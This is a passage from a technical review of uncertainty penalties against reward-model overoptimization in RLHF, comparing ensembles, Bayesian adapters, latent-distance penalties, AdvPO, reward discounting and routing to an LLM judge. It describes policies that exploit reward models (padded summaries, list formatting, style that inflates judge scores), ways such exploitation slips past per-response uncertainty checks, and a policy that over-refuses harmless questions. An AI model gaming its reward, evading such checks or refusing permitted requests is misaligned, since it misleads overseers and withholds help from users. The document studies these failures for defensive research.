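Best-of-N sampling removes the time trend, because all candidates come from one fixed policy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty from the Bayesian adapter grew as N increased. Responses selected from larger samples have higher proxy rewards, so high-scoring candidates apparently had a larger u than typical ones. A useful estimate should behave this way, but good responses also score high. If u grew in proportion to the score, the penalty would also grow with N but would not change which response is selected.

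In those experiments the penalty improved the gold reward of the chosen responses, which it couldn't have done if it had depended only on the score. This is indirect evidence that u was larger for overrated candidates than for good ones with equally high scores. The same study scored many candidates for each prompt with both a proxy and a gold model. Fitting the coefficient c within each prompt on data like this would test the point directly and require no new training.

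The prediction-error penalty of Yu and colleagues also improved the choice among candidate answers in school mathematics, but a reward model doesn't necessarily overrate a wrong answer.

Miao and colleagues examined individual responses that exploited the reward and found that they tended to be outliers in InfoRM's latent space. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding, however, often did not exploit the reward. So whether a distance score detects exploitation or only novelty can depend on the representation used.

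This is stronger evidence than a rising average, because it concerns individual responses. But the ordinary responses in this comparison come largely from the reference policy, while those that exploit the reward come from a policy that has moved away from it. Almost any measure of drift would separate the two groups to some extent. A harder test would check whether, among the optimized policy's responses alone, the outliers have more inflated scores than the rest. Labels of exploitation probably also favour conspicuous cases, because labellers can easily recognize looping phrases but may approve a plausible answer that confidently states a falsehood.

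### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Ensembles of separately trained reward models are the standard that methods using less compute try to match. The reward models in an ensemble disagree more as optimization proceeds. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most with a small KL coefficient and between models with different pretraining seeds.

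Part of this decline may instead occur because an optimized policy often produces similar answers each time, which leaves smaller real differences in quality to rank. Suppose each reward model adds its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 2, the scores of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though neither model has become less reliable.

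The greater difficulty is error that all members have in common. Write the score of member k as

r̂_k = r* + c + d_k

where c is the shared error and d_k is the member's own. The variance between members depends only on the d_k. If five members score a padded summary at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 and its true value is 1, the average is 2 points too high while the standard deviation is 0.16. Adding members makes the average of the d_k smaller but leaves c unchanged.

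Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by training policies against each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against an ensemble that averaged the five models' scores. They then tracked how the policies' outputs changed.

| Task | Preference data | After training against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant dialogue | About 8% of responses are lists, whether preferred or rejected | About 50% are lists |
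| Summaries of Reddit posts | Preferred summaries are slightly longer and copy slightly more | Summaries are twice as long, and the longest copied sequence also doubles |
| Factual news summaries | No preference pairs; labels state whether a text supports a claim | Summaries are much shorter and contain fewer numbers |

The policies trained against individual members mostly changed in the same ways, although for lists this was true of only three of the five. Ensembles helped little on news summaries. The researchers suggest that every reward model led to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, since these have few claims that can be wrong.

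Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a small change in the model alters which response wins, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy's outputs away from that boundary, into regions where all ensemble members extrapolate the same wrong rule. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout, and recommend estimates that explicitly represent how far the outputs are from the preference data.

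The problem is probably worse for ensembles of small heads or low-rank adapters. Even members with different pretraining seeds shared the errors in the table, and these ensembles build all their members on one pretrained network. Errors from this network are part of c for every member.

Distance scores could detect some of these changes. Summaries twice as long as usual should stand out in any embedding that represents length. Lists are harder to detect because each one resembles responses already in the data. Suppose one of 128 independent coordinates is 1 for a list and 0 otherwise, and 8 percent of the reference responses are lists. A list is then 3.4 standard deviations from the mean on this coordinate. But with typical values on the other 127 coordinates, its Mahalanobis distance is only 11.8, compared with 11.3 for a response without a list.

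With λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.05 points from the list's reward, and the list's distance is well below the outlier threshold of 13.0. If a policy wrote every answer as a list, each response would still look ordinary on its own. Counting lists across a few hundred outputs would reveal the change, but the penalty is calculated separately for each response.

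## Turning an estimate into a penalty

An uncertainty estimate that rises on exploited responses helps only if it changes which responses the policy produces. A developer who uses the rule r̂ − λu has to choose whether u is a standard deviation or a variance, how large λ should be, and whether to penalize responses one at a time or as a batch. Other options are to divide the reward instead of subtracting from it, or to send uncertain cases to a better judge.

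### Standard deviation or variance

Most methods provide both a standard deviation σ and a variance σ², and a penalty can subtract either. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance. Yang and colleagues tried both in best-of-N sampling with their Bayesian adapter and found similar results, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance at low KL divergence. They expect the variance to penalize very uncertain responses more heavily. With the same λ, the variance penalty is larger only when σ is above 1. With λ = 1, subtracting the variance instead of the standard deviation lowers the reward by 2.25 instead of 1.5 when σ is 1.5, but by 0.09 instead of 0.3 when σ is 0.3.

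Whether σ is above 1 depends on the scale of the rewards, which can increase with longer training, for example. As with predicted spreads, rescaling the rewards can change the ranking of responses under a variance penalty but not under a standard-deviation penalty. The table shows this for the good response B (score 1.7, σ = 0.3) and the overrated response D (score 2.4, σ = 1.5) from the earlier example.

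| Penalty | B | D | B, rewards doubled | D, rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 1.55 | 1.65 | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| 0.3σ² | 1.67 | 1.73 | 3.29 | 2.10 |

Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the variance penalty as doubling λ, so B overtakes D. To keep the optimal policy unchanged in reinforcement learning, a developer would have to double β and, with a variance penalty, also halve λ.

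### When the penalized reward is a lower bound

The penalized score r̂ − λu is a lower confidence bound only if λu is at least as large as the likely overestimate. D's score is 1.9 points too high and its u is 1.5, so the bound holds for D only if λ is at least 1.27. But λ = 1 was already enough for B to be chosen, so a penalty can improve the choice even when it is too small to give a lower bound.

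A bound does provide a guarantee, though. Suppose no score is off by more than λu in either direction. Let ŷ be the response with the highest penalized reward and y° the one that is truly best. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − λu(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y°) − λu(y°) ≥ r*(y°) − 2λu(y°)

The chosen response is worse than the best response, y°, by at most 2λu(y°). For a given λ, this bound depends only on the uncertainty about y°, no matter how many responses are overrated. The bound grows with λ, so once λ is large enough for it to hold, raising λ further only loosens it.

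If the true reward has a normal posterior with mean r̂ and standard deviation σ, the probability that it lies above r̂ − λσ is Φ(λ), which is 84 percent for λ = 1 and 98 percent for λ = 2. With a variance penalty, λσ², the confidence level depends on σ. For λ = 1, the penalized reward is a 62 percent lower bound when σ = 0.3 and a 93 percent lower bound when σ = 1.5.

These percentages may not hold for the response that selection picks. They do hold if u comes from a correct posterior, which already accounts for the data that produced the scores. But u may only describe the typical size of errors across responses. In that case, if the errors are normal with standard deviation u, a λ of 2 leaves about 12 of 512 candidates with a penalized reward above their true reward, and selection favours those 12. Keeping the penalized reward from exceeding the true reward for all 512 candidates with 95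 percent probability takes a λ of about 3.7, and doing so for 12,500 candidates takes about 4.5.

The confidence region behind the final-layer formula avoids this problem because it covers every possible response at once, but it must be very wide to do so. For a normal posterior over 4,096 output weights, a 95 percent region extends about 65 standard deviations in every direction. A penalty of that size would outweigh almost any difference in score.

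Even then, the bound doesn't cover misspecification error. Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so a bound has a definite meaning only if it is on the difference between the scores of two responses to that prompt.

Yu and colleagues' penalized reward can exceed the original reward, so they are wrong to call it a lower confidence bound. Their rescaling shifts u so that its average is zero, which makes it negative for typical responses, and subtracting a negative number raises the score. In one of their examples, a correct solution to a word problem has a reward of 0.31 and a penalized reward of 1.72. The penalized reward can still be used to rank responses in best-of-N sampling, because the shift adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

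### Deriving the penalty from a worst case

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over all plausible rewards leaves only their mean μ. A developer who trusted the posterior and wanted the highest expected reward would therefore ignore the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive a bonus for uncertainty from one Bayesian reading of the objective, but they get their penalty by assuming that the posterior may be wrong in a harmful direction.

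Let p be the distribution of the reward r for one response. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays η for each nat of KL divergence from p. The effective reward is the result:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + η · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, let Z = E_p[ e^(−r/η) ] and define Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/η) / Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the divergence of any Q from Q* gives

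KL(Q ‖ Q*) = KL(Q ‖ p) + E_Q[r]/η + log Z

and therefore

E_Q[r] + η · KL(Q ‖ p) = −η log Z + η · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore −η log Z. Hahami and colleagues set η equal to the policy's KL coefficient β, which gives the effective reward

−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

Two familiar rules are special cases. When η is very large, the adversary leaves p almost unchanged, and the effective reward is close to the ensemble mean. As η approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest-scoring member, and the effective reward approaches the ensemble minimum. Coste and colleagues tested both rules. They note that averaging doesn't stop a policy from exploiting one faulty member, whereas taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward.

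Between these extremes, expanding the logarithm gives

μ − σ²/(2η) + κ₃/(6η²) − κ₄/(24η³) + …

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative if the distribution has a long tail of low rewards, and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2η). For a normal distribution all later terms are zero, so this is the exact answer, and with η = β the coefficient is λ = 1/(2β).

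With β = 0.1, this gives λ = 5, and a response with σ = 0.5 loses 1.25 points, or 2.5 standard deviations. In the optimal policy, the penalty makes the response about 270,000 times less likely, while an overestimate of one standard deviation makes it only 148 times more likely. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is half a standard deviation and offsets only half of such an overestimate. In general, the penalty equals σ/(2β) standard deviations, so the rule penalizes highly uncertain responses heavily and the rest lightly.

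### Where the Gaussian formula fails

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference between the exact reward and the variance penalty with an ensemble of ten, in which eight members score a suspicious response high and two score it low. If the eight give it a 2 and the two give it a −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| η | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
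| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

With η = β = 0.2, the Gaussian formula gives 1.2 − 2.56/0.4 = −5.2, far below every member's score. The exact value is −0.2 · log(0.8e^(−10) + 0.2e^(10)), or about −1.68. The exact reward can never fall below the lowest score, but the Gaussian result does here whenever η is below 0.4. At η = 1, however, the Gaussian formula gives a smaller penalty than the exact one because it doesn't account for the long tail of low scores.

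The Gaussian formula also penalizes a response when some members score it higher than the rest. If the two dissenting members gave the response a 6 instead of a −2, the variance would still be 2.56. At η = 0.2, the formula would give −3.6, whereas the exact value would be 2.04, even though no member scored the response below 2.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles. A small ensemble estimates the later terms poorly, and when β is small, one low score dominates the exact formula. Ten scores are also only a sample, so the true reward could lie below all of them. But −5.2 is four standard deviations below the mean, which is hard to justify when the two lowest scores are both −2. Final-layer formulas and Bayesian adapters have less of this problem because they assume a normal distribution, though that assumption may be wrong.

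Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that setting η equal to β is a simplification. The KL coefficient β limits how far the policy moves from the reference, while η represents distrust of the reward distribution. Zhang, Ton and colleagues used β = 0 in their experiments to provoke overoptimization. Setting η to the same value there would make the penalty infinite for any normal distribution. The value λ = 1/(2β) also requires a calibrated σ. If the true variance is four times the estimate, λ has to be four times as large. Tuning λ freely may partly compensate for such errors.

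### One worst case for the whole batch

Penalizing every response by its own u assumes the worst about each one separately. With the final-layer formula, a single set of output weights φ generally can't produce all these worst cases at once. Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), the training method that Zhang, Ton and colleagues propose, instead looks for one worst-case set of weights for all the policy's responses together. Its objective is

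max over π, min over φ of E[ φᵀe(x,y) ] − E[ φᵀe(x,y_ref) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The minimum is over all φ in the confidence region √((φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂)) ≤ b, where φ̂ are the fitted weights. The responses y_ref are acceptable answers to the same prompts, such as the preferred responses in the training data or the reference policy's outputs.

Let g be the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of the reference responses. The reward part of the objective is then φᵀg. Its minimum follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

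min over φ of φᵀg = φ̂ᵀg − b · √( gᵀM⁻¹g )

and the worst-case weights are φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g). The penalty thus has the same form as the confidence width for one response, but it applies to the average shift g. During training, each response gets the reward

r̂(x,y) − b · e(x,y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √( gᵀM⁻¹g )

The program multiplies M⁻¹ by g only once per batch. After that, the penalty for each response takes one dot product. With a 4,096-dimensional embedding, that is 4,096 multiplications per response, compared with about 17 million to compute a separate confidence width for each one.

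Suppose M is the identity matrix, b = 1, and a policy gives two answers, one 3 units longer than the reference answers and one 3 units shorter. A penalty on each answer subtracts 3 points from both. AdvPO penalizes the average shift, which is zero, so it subtracts nothing. If the fitted weight on length is too high by 1, the long answer's score is 3 points too high and the short answer's is 3 points too low, so the average is correct. Penalizing each answer separately amounts to assuming that the weight is too high for the long answer and too low for the short one, which can't both be true.

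Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove the general result that, with the same b, the AdvPO penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties, because the length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors. A smaller penalty isn't better in itself, since a developer could also reduce separate penalties by lowering λ. The advantage comes from averaging, which cancels the parts of the vectors that point in opposite directions. In their experiments, policies trained with AdvPO won more comparisons than those trained with separate penalties.

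Averaging over a batch can also reveal a change that penalties on individual answers miss. In the earlier example with 128 coordinates, a list had a Mahalanobis distance of 11.8, compared with 11.3 for an ordinary answer, so the penalty hardly changed when a policy wrote only lists. In the average over a large batch, variations in the other 127 coordinates nearly cancel, leaving a shift towards lists of 3.4 standard deviations, compared with about zero for a batch like the reference.

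The calculation assumes that the reward model's error is linear in the embedding. If it isn't, the same cancellation is a risk, because the penalty can cancel when the errors don't. For example, if the reward model overrates both very long and very short answers, the penalty is still zero.

A policy can also exploit the reward model differently for different kinds of prompt. Suppose there are nine kinds, and the policy moves 3 units in a different direction for each, with all nine directions at right angles. With b = 1, separate penalties subtract 3 points from each response, while AdvPO subtracts only 3/√9 = 1 point. The smaller penalty is enough only if b covers the errors in all nine directions together. If the fitted weight is too high by 1 in each direction, the true weights are √9 = 3 away from the fitted ones, so b has to be 3, even though b = 1 would cover any single error. Optimization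 makes this combination of errors more likely because it favours directions in which the reward model's errors raise the score.

The penalty is zero when the policy's average embedding matches that of the reference responses. Without reference responses, g would be the policy's average embedding, and the penalty would grow with its distance from the origin, even though the origin needn't correspond to a good answer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues show that including reference responses steers the policy towards them, and argue that this prevents excessive pessimism if those responses are reasonably good. If they are poor, the penalty steers the policy towards poor responses.

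### Choosing the coefficient

A value of λ can only be interpreted relative to the scales of u and r̂. Miao and colleagues recommend λ = 0.1 for a Mahalanobis distance that is usually around 11. Sun and colleagues got the best results with λ = 10 for an overlap score between 0 and 1. Before comparing coefficients, a developer has to rescale u and r̂, as Yu and colleagues do by giving each a variance of 1.

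In their tests on school mathematics, raising λ on these rescaled scores from 0.25 to 1.5 increased accuracy with 512 candidates from 72.5 to 80.2 percent. Raising λ further made little difference, even when they ignored the reward entirely. The penalty helped more under heavier optimization. The best λ added 9.8 points at 512 candidates, but only 3.2 points when each setting used its best number of candidates.

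This suggests that setting λ too low does more harm than setting it too high, at least for problems where typical answers are often right. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning. But on two harder benchmarks, choosing by u alone did better than combining it with the reward, so a coefficient that works on one task may be wrong for another.

In reinforcement learning, too much pessimism can prevent learning. Sun and colleagues compared three values of the coefficient λ for their overlap penalty. With λ = 0, training went much as it did with an ordinary reward model, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to explore and didn't learn a stable strategy. Zhai and colleagues found that a penalty from their adapter ensemble eliminated overoptimization and improved the gold reward, but lowered the proxy reward. The lower proxy reward isn't a loss in itself, since part of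 it was inflated, but Zhai and colleagues are concerned that the penalty discourages good unfamiliar responses as well as bad ones.

Subtracting a penalty also changes the size of the training signal. PPO implementations often divide rewards by their running standard deviation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues found that this standard deviation kept growing during training, so the scaled rewards shrank and learning suffered. They turned the scaling off, but subtracting the penalty then acted like a lower learning rate, so they rescaled the penalized reward to its original size using the ratio of the running means.

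Rescaling the penalized reward by a ratio of means is risky when the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. If the average reward is 2.0 before the penalty and 0.5 after it, restoring the original average requires multiplying by 4. If all scores were 0.4 lower, the averages would be 1.6 and 0.1 and the factor would be 16, although the reward model would predict the same preferences. The factor also multiplies the reward's weight relative to the KL term. A ratio of standard deviations would not depend on the level.

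Researchers can use a gold reward to choose λ in experiments, but a developer training a real policy doesn't have one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues choose b by tracking the average uncertainty of each batch, which should level off late in training, and the average reward on validation prompts, which they record every 100 steps. They prefer the b that reaches the highest validation reward. If b is too small, the confidence region may not contain the true weights, and if b is too large, the policy learns little.

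If the validation reward comes from the same reward model, it can't be used to detect exploitation, because an exploiting policy scores well on it too. The uncertainty curve is then the only safeguard, and it stays flat for any error that u misses. A few hundred human ratings of the policy's current outputs would be a more direct check. Fitting them to r̂ and u, as the previous section describes for gold rewards, gives an estimate of λ. The developer would have to repeat this as the policy changes.

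### Dividing instead of subtracting

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* replaces subtraction with a reciprocal discount:

μ / (1 + λU)

Here μ is the estimated value of an action, and U is a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across an ensemble of value estimates and one across annotators. The action keeps half its value if λU = 1 and a quarter if λU = 3. The paper's case for this form is that a positive value stays positive however uncertain it is, and that the value falls more gently than under an exponential discount, μ · e^(−λU), which would leave 5 percent at λU = 3.

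Dividing the score works only if zero has a fixed meaning. Dividing a negative score raises it, so uncertainty helps bad responses. For example, a score of −4 with λU = 1 becomes −2. The paper's proofs therefore require a positive μ, but Bradley-Terry scores can be negative and have no natural zero.

| | Certain response (λU = 0) | Uncertain response (λU = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.2 | 2.0 |
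| After discounting | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Original score, shifted down by 3 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| After discounting | −1.8 | −0.5 |

The certain response ranks higher before the shift and lower after it, though the reward model's predicted preference doesn't change. Subtracting the penalty gives the same ranking both times. The paper objects that a linear penalty, cut off at zero, removes the learning signal for uncertain actions. But RLHF rewards can be negative, so a penalty doesn't need the cutoff.

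The experiments used simulated grids and simulated robots, not language models. On the largest grid, discounting reduced visits to rewarded traps in the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. The paper presents this drop as intended, since the traps gave the agent reward. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent rarely reached the goal either.

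### Leaving uncertain responses out

A filter discards responses whose u exceeds a threshold. In best-of-N sampling, the program then picks the response with the highest proxy reward from the rest. In the example, a threshold of 1 removes D, so the program chooses B. Only the order of the uncertainties matters, so the developer doesn't have to convert u into units of reward. But a response just below the threshold gets no penalty for its uncertainty, while one just above it is discarded however high its proxy reward.

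In reinforcement learning, dropping a response is milder than penalizing it, because the update stops rewarding the policy for that response but doesn't lower the response's probability. If the policy still drifts toward responses the reward model is uncertain about, more of each batch exceeds the uncertainty threshold and is dropped, which leaves less data to train on.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

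Penalties and filters treat a response as bad when the reward model is uncertain about it. A third option is to have a stronger model judge it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. A correct proof can then keep its high reward even if its originality made the reward model uncertain.

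Their reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts how far the first is ahead. This design avoids the arbitrary level that makes the uncertainty of a single score hard to interpret. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, and its covariance matrix uses the same slope weights as the Bayesian linear head. The predicted lead is

f / u, with u = √( 1 + c · v )

where f is the raw lead, v its epistemic variance and c a scaling constant. This is a reciprocal discount too, but here dividing makes sense, because a lead of zero means that neither response is better. Uncertainty moves the prediction towards a tie.

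If u exceeds a threshold, the judge decides whether the first response is better, worse or tied. The program converts a win into a probability of 1 − ε and then into a lead, which would be 4.6 points if ε were 0.01. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses, and each response's training signal is its average lead over the other three, so no response needs a score of its own. But the method treats every clear verdict as nearly certain, so a wrong verdict can count for more than several cautious predictions by the reward model.

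Xu, Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 comparisons. They then compared sending pairs to the judge based on uncertainty with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
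| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5 percent of pairs to the judge achieved 86 percent of the improvement the judge could provide, compared with 36 percent for random pairs. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty still did better for the same running time. It reached 89.2 percent in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1 percent.

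Each hard pair in RM-Bench contains a better answer and a worse one with a more attractive style. The reward model alone ranked only 44.9 percent of these pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. With 44.1 percent of all pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on the hard ones rose to 65.3 percent, but the judge alone reached 78.9 percent. Many of the remaining errors must therefore be pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly with a u too low to reach the threshold.

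The gains in policy training were smaller. With 18.3 percent of comparisons sent to the judge, the trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 29.8 percent, compared with 28.5 percent with random routing and 28.1 percent without the judge. Sending 18.3 percent of comparisons to the judge still took more than 21,000 calls for about 20,000 prompts. With a fixed threshold, the number of calls also grows if heavier optimization makes the policy's responses less familiar. The judge is a language model that also makes errors, and a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to exploit them.

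## How well penalized optimization works in practice

In most published trials, subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the reward gave better final responses than optimizing the reward alone. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, and in several trials part of the gain came from something other than the penalty. A penalty that helps in best-of-N sampling may not help in policy training, where the policy can learn to write responses that the reference policy would almost never produce.

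### Caution on reasoning problems

Yu and colleagues tested caution, the penalty based on prediction error, in best-of-N sampling. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was small, comparable in size to others with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. They then sampled up to 512 candidate answers for each problem in the GSM8K test set and in two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. They graded answers only on correctness, so the trial needed no judge.

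| Benchmark | Candidates | Reward only | Uncertainty only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best N | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Best N | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Best N | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 512 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With 512 candidates, the penalty added 9.6 points on GSM8K. But a developer would draw fewer candidates if the reward model did better with fewer. When each method used its best N, the best-of-N counterpart of early stopping, the penalty added 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues emphasize a 15.5 percent gain, but that figure is relative and compares the penalized method at its best N with the unpenalized reward model at 512.

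Most of the gain didn't require the reward. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, selecting by u alone achieved 8.8 of the 9.6 points, and on the two harder benchmarks, u alone did better than u combined with the reward. The gain therefore seems to have come mainly from reducing the influence of a reward model that was inaccurate on these problems. If the penalty had worked by identifying unreliable scores, the remaining scores should still have helped, and the combination should have done best. On BigBench-Hard, the candidate with the highest reward out of 512 was correct only 1.7 percent of the time, so almost any rule that gave the reward less weight would probably have helped.

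The uncertainty estimate favours correct answers to some extent. Selecting by u reached 22.1 percent accuracy on BigBench-Hard. Choosing a candidate at random can't exceed 17.3 percent, the reward model's best result at any N, because random choice is the same as best-of-N with N = 1. But the predictor was never trained on answers to BigBench-Hard questions, so it can't have learned which answers to them are typical. It probably favours answers laid out like GSM8K solutions.

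Formatting can affect the results because the prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed format. In the two examples that Yu and colleagues discuss, the penalty favours a correct answer in that format and lowers the score of a wrong one that ignores it. If the scoring program doesn't count correct answers in other formats, part of the gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

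Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the candidates, also favours typical answers and needs no reward model. The main comparison includes only the three methods in the table. Adding majority voting would have shown how much caution adds to a simple preference for typical answers.

### A Bayesian adapter with 12,500 candidates

Yang and colleagues ran a gold-proxy experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the result for every smaller N from the same responses. To do this, they sorted the responses to each prompt by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. Response i wins a random draw of N if it is in the draw and the other N − 1 responses all rank below it. The expected gold reward is therefore

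R(N) = Σ_i [ C(i−1, N−1) / C(12500, N) ] · r*(x, y_i)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The top-ranked response has a weight of N/12,500. At N = 12,500 the estimate depends on a single response per prompt, so the curve is least precise where optimization is heaviest.

With one reward model and no penalty, the gold reward started to fall at high KL divergence. The penalty from the Bayesian adapter gave considerably better results. Averaging an ensemble also did much better than using a single reward model, and adding the Bayesian penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues report these results only as curves of normalized reward.

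For a developer who wants to avoid an ensemble, the most useful comparison is between one reward model with the Bayesian penalty and a plain ensemble. The two appear on separate plots, so readers can only compare them by eye. The ensemble also seems to use the average score without subtracting the members' disagreement. The improvement from adding the Bayesian penalty therefore doesn't show that it works better than a penalty based on the ensemble's own variance, which requires no extra model runs once the members have scored a response.

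A larger reward model would have been another natural baseline. The linearized Bayesian adapter roughly doubles the compute needed to score a response, and a developer could use the same compute to run a proxy about twice as large. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward declined less with larger proxies, and a proxy with 70 million parameters is very small, so doubling its size might have achieved some of the same benefit.

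Yang and colleagues conclude that the method also works in RLHF and that gold reward is highest without a KL penalty, but their results section covers only best-of-N sampling.

### A predicted spread in policy training

Sun and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from HH-RLHF, with reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o wrote a reference response to each test prompt. GPT-4o-mini was given the two responses in random order and judged whether the policy's was better. The table gives each policy's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

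| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.6% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Reward model trained on augmented data | 49.2% | 576 |
| Multi-head model, lowest score | 40.7% | 832 |
| Ensemble of five, average | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, average minus variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
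| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM's policy beat the ordinary reward model's by 5.6 points. The judge's verdicts determined the training step at which each baseline was evaluated. This gave the baselines nearly ideal early stopping, so PURM's advantage can't come only from their getting worse later in training. Without the penalty (λ = 0), PURM does about as well as the ordinary reward model, so the advantage seems to come from the penalty. PURM also needs only one reward model, while the ensembles need five.

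Sun and colleagues give no error bars for these win rates, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model with a better-tuned KL coefficient. The claim that PURM allows longer training than ensembles do is also weak, because all the step counts are multiples of 64 and PURM may have peaked only one evaluation later.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also be unreliable. Training with even the ordinary reward model brought a 3-billion-parameter policy almost level with GPT-4o. The policy is unlikely to have been as good an assistant, so GPT-4o-mini probably gives higher scores for some features that training increased, perhaps length or style. If so, the win rate also partly measures exploitation.

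There is some direct evidence that the penalty prevented a real failure. Sun and colleagues show two harmless questions that the policy trained with the ordinary reward model refused to answer, while the policy trained with PURM responded normally. A policy can refuse too often when its reward model has learned that cautious answers are safe, and a judge comparing helpfulness should notice these refusals.

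### Distance in InfoRM's latent space

In 2025, Miao and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis penalty on policies from four base models: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. They trained with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and GPT-4 judged the responses. They also tested on AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety.

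InfoRM changes the reward model itself, so to isolate the effect of the penalty, the table compares policies trained with the same InfoRM reward model. Each number is the win rate of the policy with the latent penalty minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Test prompts | Llama2-7B, against no penalty | Llama2-7B, against KL penalty | Mistral-7B, against no penalty | Mistral-7B, against KL penalty |
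|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | +4.0 | +44.0 | +12.1 | +34.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | +1.0 | +22.0 | +7.2 | +27.1 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | +22.9 | +5.8 | +21.7 | +6.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +23.2 | +4.2 | +21.3 | +8.5 |

The latent penalty helped most on safety prompts and only a little on general requests. The KL penalty was nearly as good on safety prompts but made the policies much less helpful, as one would expect if the KL coefficient was too high for the helpfulness prompts. The latent penalty beat the only KL setting tested for each reward model, but it may not beat every KL setting. A lower coefficient might have kept more of the helpfulness but made the policies somewhat less safe.

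Miao and colleagues also compared their policies with one trained against an ensemble with a variance penalty. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, the policy trained with the latent penalty beat the ensemble policy by 34.4 points. The policy trained with InfoRM and no penalty beat it by 33.1 points, so nearly all of the advantage came from the reward model.

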